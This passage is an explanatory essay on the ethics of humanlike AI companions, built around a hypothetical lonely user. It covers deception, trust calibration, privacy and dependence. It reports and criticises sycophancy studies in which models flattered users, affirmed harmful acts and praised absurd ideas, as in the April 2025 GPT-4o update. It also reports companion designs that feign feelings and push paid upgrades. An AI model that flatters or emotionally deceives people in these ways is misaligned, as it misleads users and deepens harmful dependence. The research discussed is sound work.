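Kaczmarek starts from a duty to try not to be wrong about ourselves and the world. An accurate picture helps us do other things that matter, and honesty with oneself also matters for its own sake. Self-deception like the man's violates this duty, so it is morally problematic even when it is harmless. But the duty is only prima facie, which means other considerations, possibly including relief from loneliness, can outweigh it. She thinks blame is very rarely appropriate, and that it depends on how capable the person is, why they are doing it and what is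 likely to come of it. Owen may be justified in telling himself, "I shouldn't settle for simulation", but his sister may not be entitled to tell him so.

This is probably the most humane of the answers, and it explains something the others don't. Even if Owen is right about Robin, he may have wrongly persuaded himself that he isn't lonely or, because Robin never minds anything he does, that he is easy to live with. A notice that Robin is a machine wouldn't correct either belief.

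However, it would be unfair to hold the user solely responsible. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) presents users as active participants in their own deception, and acknowledges that this may seem harsh. It suggests, more hopefully, that people who take part can also take back some control. But it points out that the cues that draw people in, such as typing dots and empathetic phrasing, also make a chatbot easy to use. The company chose these cues, and Owen can't avoid them by being careful.

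Peters asks whether a false belief in a chatbot's feelings can be excusable. An irrational belief is "epistemically innocent" if it brings a significant benefit to someone's knowledge or understanding and a less faulty belief would not have done so. Suppose Owen's belief that Robin had feelings gave him the confidence to join a club, where he learned a lot about other people. The belief would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because he might have gained the same confidence by pretending that Robin had feelings.

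Nobody knows how many people in deep relationships with AI deceive themselves and how many knowingly play a role. The University of Warsaw, in an article on Kaczmarek's work, calls for more research on this question.

### Care that nobody can return

For Monti and colleagues, the trouble with Replika would remain even if every user saw through it. They argue that a chatbot sold as a caring companion dehumanises the people who use it. The argument has four steps:

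1. Care is a response to vulnerability, and it comes from beings who know need and dependence from their own lives.
2. A person's dignity depends partly on relationships with others who can recognise them in this way.
3. Replika invites users to confide in it and promises to care, but it has no needs and can't recognise theirs.
4. The user therefore puts real care and sincerity into a relationship with nobody at the other end, and is treated as less than human.

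Monti and colleagues also worry about longer-term effects. People who get used to this thin kind of care may come to expect no more from anyone, and may treat others the same way. Companies and public services may also replace human carers with chatbots. Monti and colleagues want the law to address dignity more directly, and they see a start in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, whose explanatory materials warn against anthropomorphising AI "in a way which interferes with human dignity".

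The third premise is not enough to support the conclusion. A nurse who looks after a patient in a coma gets nothing back, and nobody thinks this makes the nurse less human. Owen differs from the nurse because a company has told him his care is returned, and charges him for it. The diaries support this narrower complaint better than the general one. One researcher had set the relationship to "friend" and asked for a "regular" selfie, but the chatbot sent a blurred "romantic" one with a prompt to upgrade to the paid version. The same researcher wasn't enjoying the conversation but stayed half an hour after dinner was ready, partly because the typing indicator tempted them to see what came next.

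The diaries are also weak evidence. Three academics were looking for problems in an app they did not want to use, and people who like their companions might describe them very differently.

### If the feelings might be real

All of these arguments assume that Robin feels nothing. Peters reports that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious, while some regard the evidence as inconclusive. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two common arguments against ascribing minds to language models. One is that the models' humanlike abilities break down in unfamiliar cases, and the other is that how they came to produce their words can be explained without a mind. They conclude that neither argument is decisive, and they would allow us to ascribe beliefs and desires to a model in an undemanding sense. They urge more caution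 about conscious experience, which missing somebody seems to require.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has proposed a rule for designers that doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. In *AI Systems Must Not Confuse Users about Their Sentience or Moral Status* (2023), he argued that a system's appearance should match its real moral status, meaning how much its interests, if any, count for their own sake. In later work, he and Jeff Sebo write that a design can break this rule by provoking stronger or weaker emotions than the system deserves, or emotions of the wrong kind.

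By this rule, "I missed you" overshoots. If chatbots ever had feelings that mattered, a bland tool that denied having any would undershoot, and its users might mistreat it without concern. Designers can't match a chatbot to its status when nobody has established what that status is. For now, the best fit with the rule seems to be a chatbot that, when asked, says that most experts doubt that systems like it feel anything and that its own statements on the subject are poor evidence. Owen would find that less comforting than Robin's greeting, but he could rely on it.

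### How human a chatbot should seem

Many writers conclude that chatbots should have fewer human cues. In *Chatbots Shouldn't Use Emojis* (2023), the philosopher Carissa Véliz responded to a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter that it loved him and added a kissing emoji. She calls a chatbot that sends a crying-with-laughter emoji doubly deceptive, because it isn't laughing and couldn't laugh. A person who lies about their feelings at least has motives that others can guess at, and can be held to account. Véliz wants informative chatbots to be noticeably different from humans. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger (2019) criticized something narrower, "dishonest anthropomorphism", which Ferrario and colleagues describe as designers strategically exploiting users' tendency to see human qualities in machines. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*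 compares humanlike replies to the tricks that some websites build into their menus and buttons.

In *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026) are more interested in how a chatbot behaves. People assume that an eloquent speaker knows the subject, that a friend will show how sure they are, and that anyone who hears enough nonsense will eventually argue or leave. A chatbot can break all three expectations. Diefenbach and Ullrich suggest that the interface could show how certain an answer is, encourage users to question themselves, and end the conversation when there is nothing more to say. Their description is too sweeping, since developers now train many chatbots to admit uncertainty. But Owen would probably benefit more if Robin ended their conversations at a sensible hour than if it only stopped using emojis.

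In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues judge whether relationships between people and AI assistants are appropriate by four values taken from human relationships: benefit, personal growth, autonomy and care. These values set only a minimum, above which people should be free to decide what sort of relationship they want. The researchers give "I missed you" as an example of a risky feature, particularly for people who suffer from persistent loneliness. They recommend that developers not intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependency, for instance by making users believe that the AI missed them. They suggest therapists as a possible model, since their professional rules combine friendliness with emotional distance. Their recommendation against the line is notable because five of the six researchers worked at Google, which develops such assistants.

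Others defend human cues. Ferrario and colleagues found arguments that a warm manner helps people who find formal interfaces intimidating, gives relief, and makes people more open to seeking care. Companionship is also a good in itself. The psychologist Paul Bloom has written that AI companions can "make for better company than many real people do" (quoted in Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?*, 2025). But inclusion is also an argument against human cues, because some of the studies they reviewed warn that humanlike defaults reproduce stereotypes and can exclude neurodivergent users.

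Very little of this rests on evidence. Ferrario and colleagues narrowed 910 records to 22 studies on the ethics of humanlike chatbots, 17 of them from 2025. Only six reported empirical work, such as interviews, workshops and experiments with imagined scenarios. Psychologists have run many more experiments on humanlike cues, but Ferrario and colleagues excluded those without explicit ethical analysis. Few studies connect such experiments with ethical analysis, so recommendations tend to go well beyond the findings. They found no tested techniques for reducing the cues, and the claims of benefit were even less developed than the claims of harm.

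Many people in the dispute also treat warmth and simulated feeling as the same thing. Robin could have greeted Owen with "It's been nine days. How did the operation go?" The software has the date and a note about the hospital, so the greeting contains nothing false, and it might have moved him just as much.

### Emojis, "I", laughter and the dead

None of these writers discusses every kind of cue, so several of the verdicts below extend their arguments to new cases.

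| View | Emojis | First-person speech | A laughing voice | Imitating a dead relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Bad if users act on the affection they suggest | "I can't open that file" is harmless, "I missed you" may not be | Worse than text, because laughter seems involuntary | Bad if the mourner acts on words the dead person never said |
| Make-believe | Fine as a character's expressions | Fine if the character drops the part when asked | Fine in a companion the user chose | Fine if the mourner knows it is a game and can end it |
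| Self-deception | Rarely matters | Matters when the user longs to be liked | Matters when it persuades someone that they are good company | Matters when it helps someone avoid accepting the death |
| Dehumanisation | Minor unless the product promises care | Wrong when it promises care | Wrong when it imitates intimacy | Wrong when a company sells it as the dead person's love |
| Matching moral status | Only ones that express no feeling | No claims to feelings without good evidence | No laughter without good evidence of amusement | The mourner should not feel bound to the software |
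| Fewer human cues | Remove them | Remove emotive language | Use a recognisably artificial voice | Don't offer it |
| Appropriate relationships | Depends on the role | Depends on the role | Depends on the role | Special caution with the recently bereaved |

Véliz singles out emojis because people react instinctively to anything that looks like a face. She cites an experiment in which people paid more into an honesty box for tea and coffee when a picture of eyes hung nearby. Later studies of such pictures have had mixed results. Her argument doesn't cover every emoji. A green tick beside a finished task expresses no feeling, and a warning triangle may help someone who reads slowly. Removing only the faces and hearts would address most of her objection.

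First-person speech is harder to remove. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes cues that developers plan, such as a name or a voice, from cues that arise because a model learned from text in which people describe their own lives. A model may therefore say "I feel" even if its developer never asked for it, though the developer can still train it not to. Babel and colleagues offer a scale of anthropomorphic deception for grading such speech. A chatbot that claims to be humanlike, to have intentions and to have a self is at the third level, but it drops to the first if it corrects users and is open about the pretence.

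A laugh is more persuasive than the words "that's funny" because people find it hard to laugh on purpose. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study in which a realistic voice produced more emotional trust than a synthetic one. A lively intonation can help a blind user follow a long answer, which is a good reason to keep it. There is no obvious similar reason for a bank's telephone system to laugh at a customer's joke, but laughter is part of what a player wants from a comedy game.

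Chatbots that imitate the dead are the most difficult case. Replika grew out of one that its co-founder, Eugenia Kuyda, built from a dead friend's text messages. Suppose Owen has a second chatbot, made from the messages of his late wife, Ruth. He knows that she is dead. Peters cites a 2023 study in which such chatbots helped people cope with grief, and mourners have long talked to photographs and gravestones. The objection that nobody can return Owen's care is also weaker here, because the dead cannot return any mourner's care.

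Unlike a photograph, the chatbot produces new sentences. One night Owen asks whether Ruth knew how sorry he was about an old quarrel, and the chatbot answers, "Of course I knew. I forgave you years ago." If he asked Robin a similar question, the answer would concern only an invented character, but Ruth was a real person, so this answer may be false, and she can't correct it. Her daughter, who remembers the quarrel differently, may also object to hearing her mother's voice say such things. The service could avoid this danger and keep most of its comfort by answering questions about what Ruth thought only with messages she had written.

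## Trust, reliance and what people tell a chatbot

Owen enjoys Robin's company and also relies on its advice. When Robin tells him to take his new tablets with food, he does. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work or be right, as people do with clocks and bridges. Trust is reliance plus the expectation that the other party cares about, or feels bound by, the fact that someone is relying on them. If Owen's sister says she will collect his prescription, he expects her to do it partly because she knows he is counting on her.

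The philosopher Annette Baier gave the usual test for telling trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which is whether a failure would be a betrayal or only a disappointment. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been late and annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

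Psychologists and engineers use the word "trust" more loosely. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which concerns how users scrutinise chatbots' answers, follows other research on people and machines in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. People can trust a calculator in this sense. A survey that finds high "trust" in chatbots may therefore show only that people expect correct answers, not loyalty.

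### Whether there is anyone to trust

Mark Ryan argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people can rely on AI but can't trust it, because it has no feelings towards them and can't bear responsibility. If Robin is wrong about the tablets, Owen may become ill and angry, but Robin hasn't betrayed him. On this view, people who say they trust an AI system are either only relying on it or trusting the people behind it.

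C. Thi Nguyen disagrees, arguing in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that to trust something is to stop questioning it. A climber trusts her rope in this way because she could hardly climb while wondering whether it would hold. People can also feel betrayed by objects they have built into their lives. This describes much chatbot use well. But if the rope snaps, the climber's complaint is against the manufacturer, not the rope, so Nguyen's account doesn't give Owen anyone to complain to either.

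That leaves the company. Baier holds that trust depends on the other party's goodwill, and a company may look after its users only while that is profitable. On Katherine Hawley's less demanding account, to trust someone is to rely on them to keep a commitment. Companies can make commitments, and Hawley's account seems better here because Owen can find out what Robin's makers have committed to do but not whether they wish him well.

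However, those commitments rarely cover a particular answer. Companies usually tell users in their terms of service to check what the chatbot says. A company can promise to test its product, correct known faults and keep conversations private, and Owen can decide whether to trust it to do these things. For the advice about the tablets, he can only rely on the answer, and how far he should depends on how often such answers are right.

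### A hundred answers, ten of them wrong

Trust is calibrated when a person's confidence in a system matches how reliable it is. (By the definitions above, this is calibrated reliance, but "calibrated trust" is the usual term.) If a chatbot gets 90% of some type of question right, a user who is 90% confident in each answer is well calibrated. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance.

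Calibration on average is of limited use because it doesn't identify individual errors. Suppose a tourist plans a long trip by asking a chatbot 100 questions about opening hours, fares and connections. The chatbot answers all of them in the same confident tone, and ten of the answers are wrong. The tourist knows the exact error rate but can't tell which ten answers are wrong.

Suppose checking an answer takes five minutes and always reveals any mistake, while a missed mistake wastes 30 minutes. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check saves an average of 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes, which is less than the five it takes. It is therefore sensible to check nothing, even though mistakes will waste an average of five hours over 100 answers.

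Now suppose the chatbot expresses doubt about 20 of its answers, and that eight of the ten mistakes are among them. A doubtful answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, so checking it saves 12 minutes on average. The other 80 answers contain only two mistakes, a rate of 2.5%, and aren't worth checking.

| What the tourist checks | Minutes spent checking | Mistakes that get through | Total minutes lost |
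|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 300 |
| 20 answers at random | 100 | 8 on average | 340 |
| All 100 answers | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| The 20 doubtful answers | 100 | 2 | 160 |

The chatbot is no more accurate than before. The gain comes only from its expressing more doubt where it is more often wrong. A warning under every answer that AI can make mistakes doesn't have this effect, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike. Doubt scattered at random would be worse than none, since the tourist would waste time on the doubtful answers and wrongly think the others were safe. The stakes matter too, so a 2.5% risk of missing a bus is tolerable, but the same risk of a dangerous drug interaction is a good reason for Owen to ring a pharmacist.

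### How manner affects reliance

Real users have much the same difficulty as the tourist. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and about half the answers each participant saw were wrong. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

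Most participants opened web pages other than AI tools either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). Participants were no more likely to check this way when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those with more trust in chatbots checked less, and they did better than others when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer whether or not it was correct.

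Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner. Half of the participants got neutral answers, and the rest got the same content with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the subject further. People agreed with the warm chatbot more often when it was wrong, but their accuracy on those questions did not fall significantly. This is possible because each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another. The harm from warmth was therefore modest in this experiment. The contrast was also fairly weak, since participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7.

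Training a chatbot to be warm can also make its answers less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, and trained five language models on the rewritten conversations. They asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions were wrong more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user suggested a false answer, and to about 12 when the user mentioned feeling sad. Two models trained in the same way to be cold showed no such general decline, so the training process alone doesn't explain the errors. These models date from 2024, and a developer who trained for accuracy and warmth together might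 avoid the trade-off. The result is still worrying for companion apps, because the users who most want warmth are often sad.

Long explanations and references can also mislead users. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were right. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), users tend to trust answers with references even when the sources are irrelevant or invented.

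The evidence that showing a model's uncertainty reduces overreliance is mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance and sources that people could check helped them when the model was wrong. Other interventions reduced overreliance but took extra time and did not reliably make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. The way uncertainty is displayed also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer made them click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have treated the display as a sign that the answer had already been checked.

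The arithmetic of the tourist's example still holds, but this means that honest doubt helps only people who act on it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) similarly argues that measuring whether a model's stated confidence matches the quality of its answers is not enough, because the risk also depends on what people do with those answers. A chatbot that says "I'm not sure about the Sunday hours, and the museum's website will have them" gives the tourist something to do, which a coloured highlight does not.

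### Eleven models and a jury of strangers

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they treated a friend badly can't look up the answer the way a tourist can look up a museum's hours, so it is hard for them to tell when the chatbot is simply taking their side. Taking their side in this way is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than is warranted.

The best-known study of its effects is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 language models affirmed what users had done or planned to do, using three sets of material:

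- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which came with answers from people, mostly popular replies on the forum site Reddit.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community's verdict was that they were.
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

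Another language model sorted the replies, and the researchers checked its judgements against human ratings. The models sided with the user in 51% of the conflicts where the community had not, and affirmed 47% of the harmful acts. In one conflict, someone had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The top human reply was that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

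The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to mean percentage points, so the gap is larger than it sounds. On the advice questions, the models affirmed the user about 87% of the time on average, more than twice as often as the human replies, which did so 39% of the time.

These percentages, including the 87%, cover only replies that clearly affirmed or clearly rejected what the user had done, so they don't measure how often models flatter people overall. The counts in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) show that this excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice questions, and 69% of the human ones. As a share of all replies, nine of the 11 models still explicitly affirmed users more often than humans did. The researchers had a fair reason for leaving out the unclear replies, since human raters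 couldn't agree on how to classify them.

### What a flattering reply does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The percentages compare people who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

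| Experiment | Participants | Certainty of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, the most realistic of the three, the differences were about one point and half a point on seven-point scales. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain this gap.

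People rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which the researchers give a percentage, people were also 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. The researchers measured two kinds of trust that roughly match the distinction between reliance and trust. Flattery raised "performance trust", the belief that the adviser is capable and dependable, by 6% to 8%. It raised "moral trust", the belief that the adviser has integrity and goodwill, by 6% to 9%.

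In the experiment on supposed authorship, participants placed more of both kinds of trust in an adviser they thought was human than in one they thought was an AI, and the gap in moral trust was about twice as large as the other. So people seem to draw something like Baier's distinction themselves. But this didn't protect them from flattery, which affected their judgement of the conflict just as much when they thought it came from a machine. The effect was also the same whether the tone was warm or neutral, but it was stronger in people who considered the adviser objective.

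People can easily mistake flattery for objectivity. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply reads like a counsellor's notes, and the model never told him he was right. In written reflections, 7% of participants who used the flattering chatbot and 8% of those who used the critical one described it as objective or unbiased.

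### Objections to the study

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human comparison in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, because popular online comments may not reflect how people behave in real social life, where they are likely to flatter each other too. Reducing sycophancy might also make chatbots seem less empathetic. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the main points of the letter and the reply in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

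Cheng and colleagues replied that no single human comparison is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict because many people expect that kind of neutrality from AI, and they got similar results with paid online raters. Their answer is reasonable, but the 49% compares models with strangers rather than with the people someone would normally confide in. It is still unknown whether models flatter people more than close friends do.

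A more serious weakness of the experiments is that the critical chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A difference between the two groups could therefore come from flattery making people more certain, criticism making them less certain, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and say that people often took neutral replies as mild agreement.

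*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, 2026) added the missing comparison. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The flattered group felt more certain of their views than the challenged group, but not significantly more certain than the neutral group. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot did.

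These results suggest that much of the effect in the *Science* study came from the criticism. They aren't conclusive, because the two teams asked different questions and the later one did not report whether people were willing to apologise. Where the effect came from may not matter much to a company deciding whether its chatbot should ever tell users they are wrong, since people who hear some criticism are readier to make amends and a flattering chatbot never offers any.

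Over the three weeks, flattery also made participants nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but was slightly less satisfied with those interactions, rating them 5.5 out of 7 against 5.7.

Letting users choose a chatbot's manner would probably not solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another style to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. But people don't welcome all flattery equally. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that they responded well to a chatbot's excitement but not to its obsequiousness.

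### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users sometimes notice flattery when there is enough of it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind most ChatGPT conversations. Within days, people posted examples of the updated model praising absurd business ideas and congratulating a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

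OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback, including thumbs-up ratings. Its pre-release tests did not specifically measure sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the other results looked good. Users in the trials had liked it, which fits what Cheng and colleagues later found.

OpenAI's models tended to affirm users both before the update and after its withdrawal. Cheng and colleagues tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update. When it took a side on the advice questions, it affirmed the user 91% of the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, also scored 91%. GPT-5 explicitly affirmed about 4% of the harmful statements, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but most of its other replies fell into the unclear category, which includes helping the user without comment.

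Models from different companies varied much more. The Decoder reports that on the Reddit conflicts, Google's Gemini sided with the user in 18% of cases and Alibaba's Qwen in 79%, so language models don't inevitably have a high rate. The tests took place between March and August 2025, and the leading companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are a poor guide to which of today's chatbots flatters least. The problem persisted in 2026. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude, which found that sycophancy was most common in relationship advice and that users sometimes pushed the model towards it.

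### Why people confide in chatbots

People who ask a chatbot for relationship advice have to describe the relationship, usually in some detail. Researchers call this self-disclosure, which means revealing personal information about oneself. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with AI instead of with people, and nearly half of adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from it.

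People tell chatbots personal things partly because a question calls for an answer, and a good answer invites another question. They also tend to return confidences, even to a machine. In a 2000 experiment by Youngme Moon, a computer told some participants things about itself, such as that it rarely got used to its full potential, before asking about their own disappointments. They gave more intimate answers than people who got only the questions. People also have a practical reason to share details, since a chatbot can't say much about a quarrel until they explain what it was about.

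People also find it easier to confide when they believe no human is listening. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about their health and feelings with an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed software controlled it were less afraid to disclose things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. Someone too ashamed to describe a symptom to a doctor may benefit from describing it to a chatbot first and learning that it is common.

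Mooradian (2024), in *Conversational Agents and Personal Privacy Harms Case Study*, asks whether confiding in a machine could do harm even if nothing leaked. He imagines iSoph, a talking adviser that reads everything on its owner's computer and watches through cameras, but can't send anything to its maker or anyone else. This rules out most privacy harms, such as identity theft, but Mooradian argues that one remains, similar to the unease of being watched through a one-way mirror. Unlike a database, a fluent conversational agent can seem like a person and set off social feelings even in people who know it is a machine, so they may feel embarrassed in front of it and start to censor themselves.

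Lucas's participants, by contrast, felt freer with a machine. Both results could be right if people relax with software because it seems not to judge them, but lose some of that ease as designers make it more like a person.

### Where the words go

Unlike the sealed iSoph, a real chatbot normally sends messages to the company's servers, and the company usually keeps a copy. Depending on its terms and the user's settings, the company may use the conversation to personalise later replies, look for misuse or train new models, and employees or contractors may read some of it. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer services whether it could train models on their chats, and said it would keep chats for up to five years if users agreed. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements and posts they see, although it said it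 would not use subjects such as health and religion for advertising.

A company may also be unable to keep its promises. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. The order covered new conversations until late September. The law in many countries protects what a patient tells a doctor, but it usually doesn't protect the same words typed into a general-purpose chatbot.

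Companies also learn a lot about people who never tell them anything. A video service could guess that Owen is lonely from when he watches films. In one way this is worse than learning it from a conversation with Robin, where he can decide what to say, because he doesn't know what the service has inferred and can't choose to withhold it.

But what he says goes much further than a guess. He tells Robin that he is lonely, that the evenings are worst, that he never made up a quarrel with Ruth, and that his sister has started drinking again. A record of his viewing contains no reasons and says very little about his sister, who hasn't agreed to any of this. A chatbot can also ask for whatever is missing. If Owen mentions that he slept badly, it can ask what was on his mind, whereas a video service has to wait for him to press a button. (This contrast may fade. Ibrahim and colleagues point out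 that assistants able to read a user's emails and documents will need to ask much less.)

The other difference is that Owen talks to Robin as he would to a friend, and a paragraph about data in the terms of service does little to change that. People share information under the norms of a particular setting, so a patient who tells a doctor about an illness hasn't agreed to tell an employer. The company designed Robin to invite Owen to confide in it, so it has good reason to treat what he says as confidential by keeping it out of advertising and pricing, letting him delete it, and, before Robin asks about something painful, reminding him who can read his answers. If the company instead used what he said on his worst evenings to decide when to offer him a more expensive subscription, Owen could fairly say that it had betrayed him.

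## Dependence and attachment

Owen follows Robin's advice about his tablets, but he could ring a pharmacist instead. This is ordinary reliance, which doesn't require any feeling for Robin. Owen's tears after his stay in hospital suggest something stronger, which could be any of these:

- **Attachment** is an emotional bond. The person wants to be near someone or something, turns to it for comfort and is distressed to lose it.
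- **Dependence** is a state in which a person keeps needing or seeking the system although it does little for them, or can't easily do without it.
- **Addiction** involves a loss of control. The person goes on using something even though it is damaging their health, work or relationships, often after trying to stop.

Attachment and dependence often occur together, but neither requires the other. A woman may be attached to a dog that now lives with her ex-husband and manage well without it. A student who can no longer write an email without ChatGPT depends on it but may feel no attachment to it.

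Psychologists first developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their parents. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) applies it to companion apps and finds the four usual signs of attachment among their users. People try to stay close to the companion, grieve when they lose it and go to it when they are upset. The fourth sign is that the bond makes them secure enough to get on with the rest of their lives, and De Freitas considers the evidence for this the weakest. In one of the surveys he cites, Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked theirs below every human relationship.

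In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that attachment is not a problem in itself. They reserve "overreliance" for emotional reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or makes someone less able to run their own life. They looked for signs of it in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding role-play. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of the conversations, but evidence of harm in only 10.5%. The figure for harm is probably too low, because a transcript can't show everything that happens after someone closes the app. Even so, a company that treated every sign of overreliance as an emergency would interrupt many people who were fine.

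### When dependence is bad

Owen depends on his spectacles, his daily medication and his sister, in the sense that he can't easily do without them, and nobody thinks he should try to. It isn't obvious why depending on Robin should be any worse.

Part of the answer is that the spectacles let Owen read, whereas someone who keeps going back to a chatbot that no longer comforts them gets very little in return. Another part is that spectacles don't take up evenings he could spend with his sister. Friends do, but they also introduce him to other people and sometimes need his help, such as a lift to the hospital. Human friendships also tend to fade when people move away or get busy, which leaves room for new ones. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of any such natural endpoint as a potentially harmful trait of companion apps.

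It also matters who controls the thing a person depends on. Robin's makers can change Robin overnight, whereas an optician can't do that to Owen's spectacles. A doctor who prescribes a drug that causes dependence is supposed to monitor the patient and reduce the dose gradually, but Robin's makers may earn more the harder it is for Owen to leave.

Harming Owen is different from wronging him. Dependence harms him if it leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been. A housebound man with no visitors may be better off depending on Robin than talking to nobody. A company wrongs him if it fails in a duty to him, for instance by designing Robin to make leaving painful, even if this does him no harm. He could also come to depend on an honest and careful product in a way that harms him, without anyone having wronged him. The duty Manzini and colleagues propose, not to design assistants to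 create emotional dependency, concerns wrongs. Experiments are needed to find out how often dependence does harm.

### Warmth in five strengths

The most informative experiment so far is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied relationship-seeking AI, models that show warmth, simulated emotion and personal investment to build a bond with the user. They wanted to vary this behaviour in measured doses, as in a drug trial.

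If researchers make a chatbot warm by writing "be warm" in its hidden instructions, a participant can undo this by asking it to be more businesslike. In simulations of such requests, models that relied on written instructions lost about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

Kirk and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. The researchers trained a second list, called a steering vector, to push the activations towards friendliness when added to them. They used about 16,000 examples, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one distant reply to the same message. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made the distant ones more probable.

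Adding the full vector produced the warmest version of the model, and adding half produced a less warm one. Leaving it out gave the ordinary model, and subtracting half or all of it produced two colder versions. In the simulated tests, users' requests barely changed how steered models behaved.

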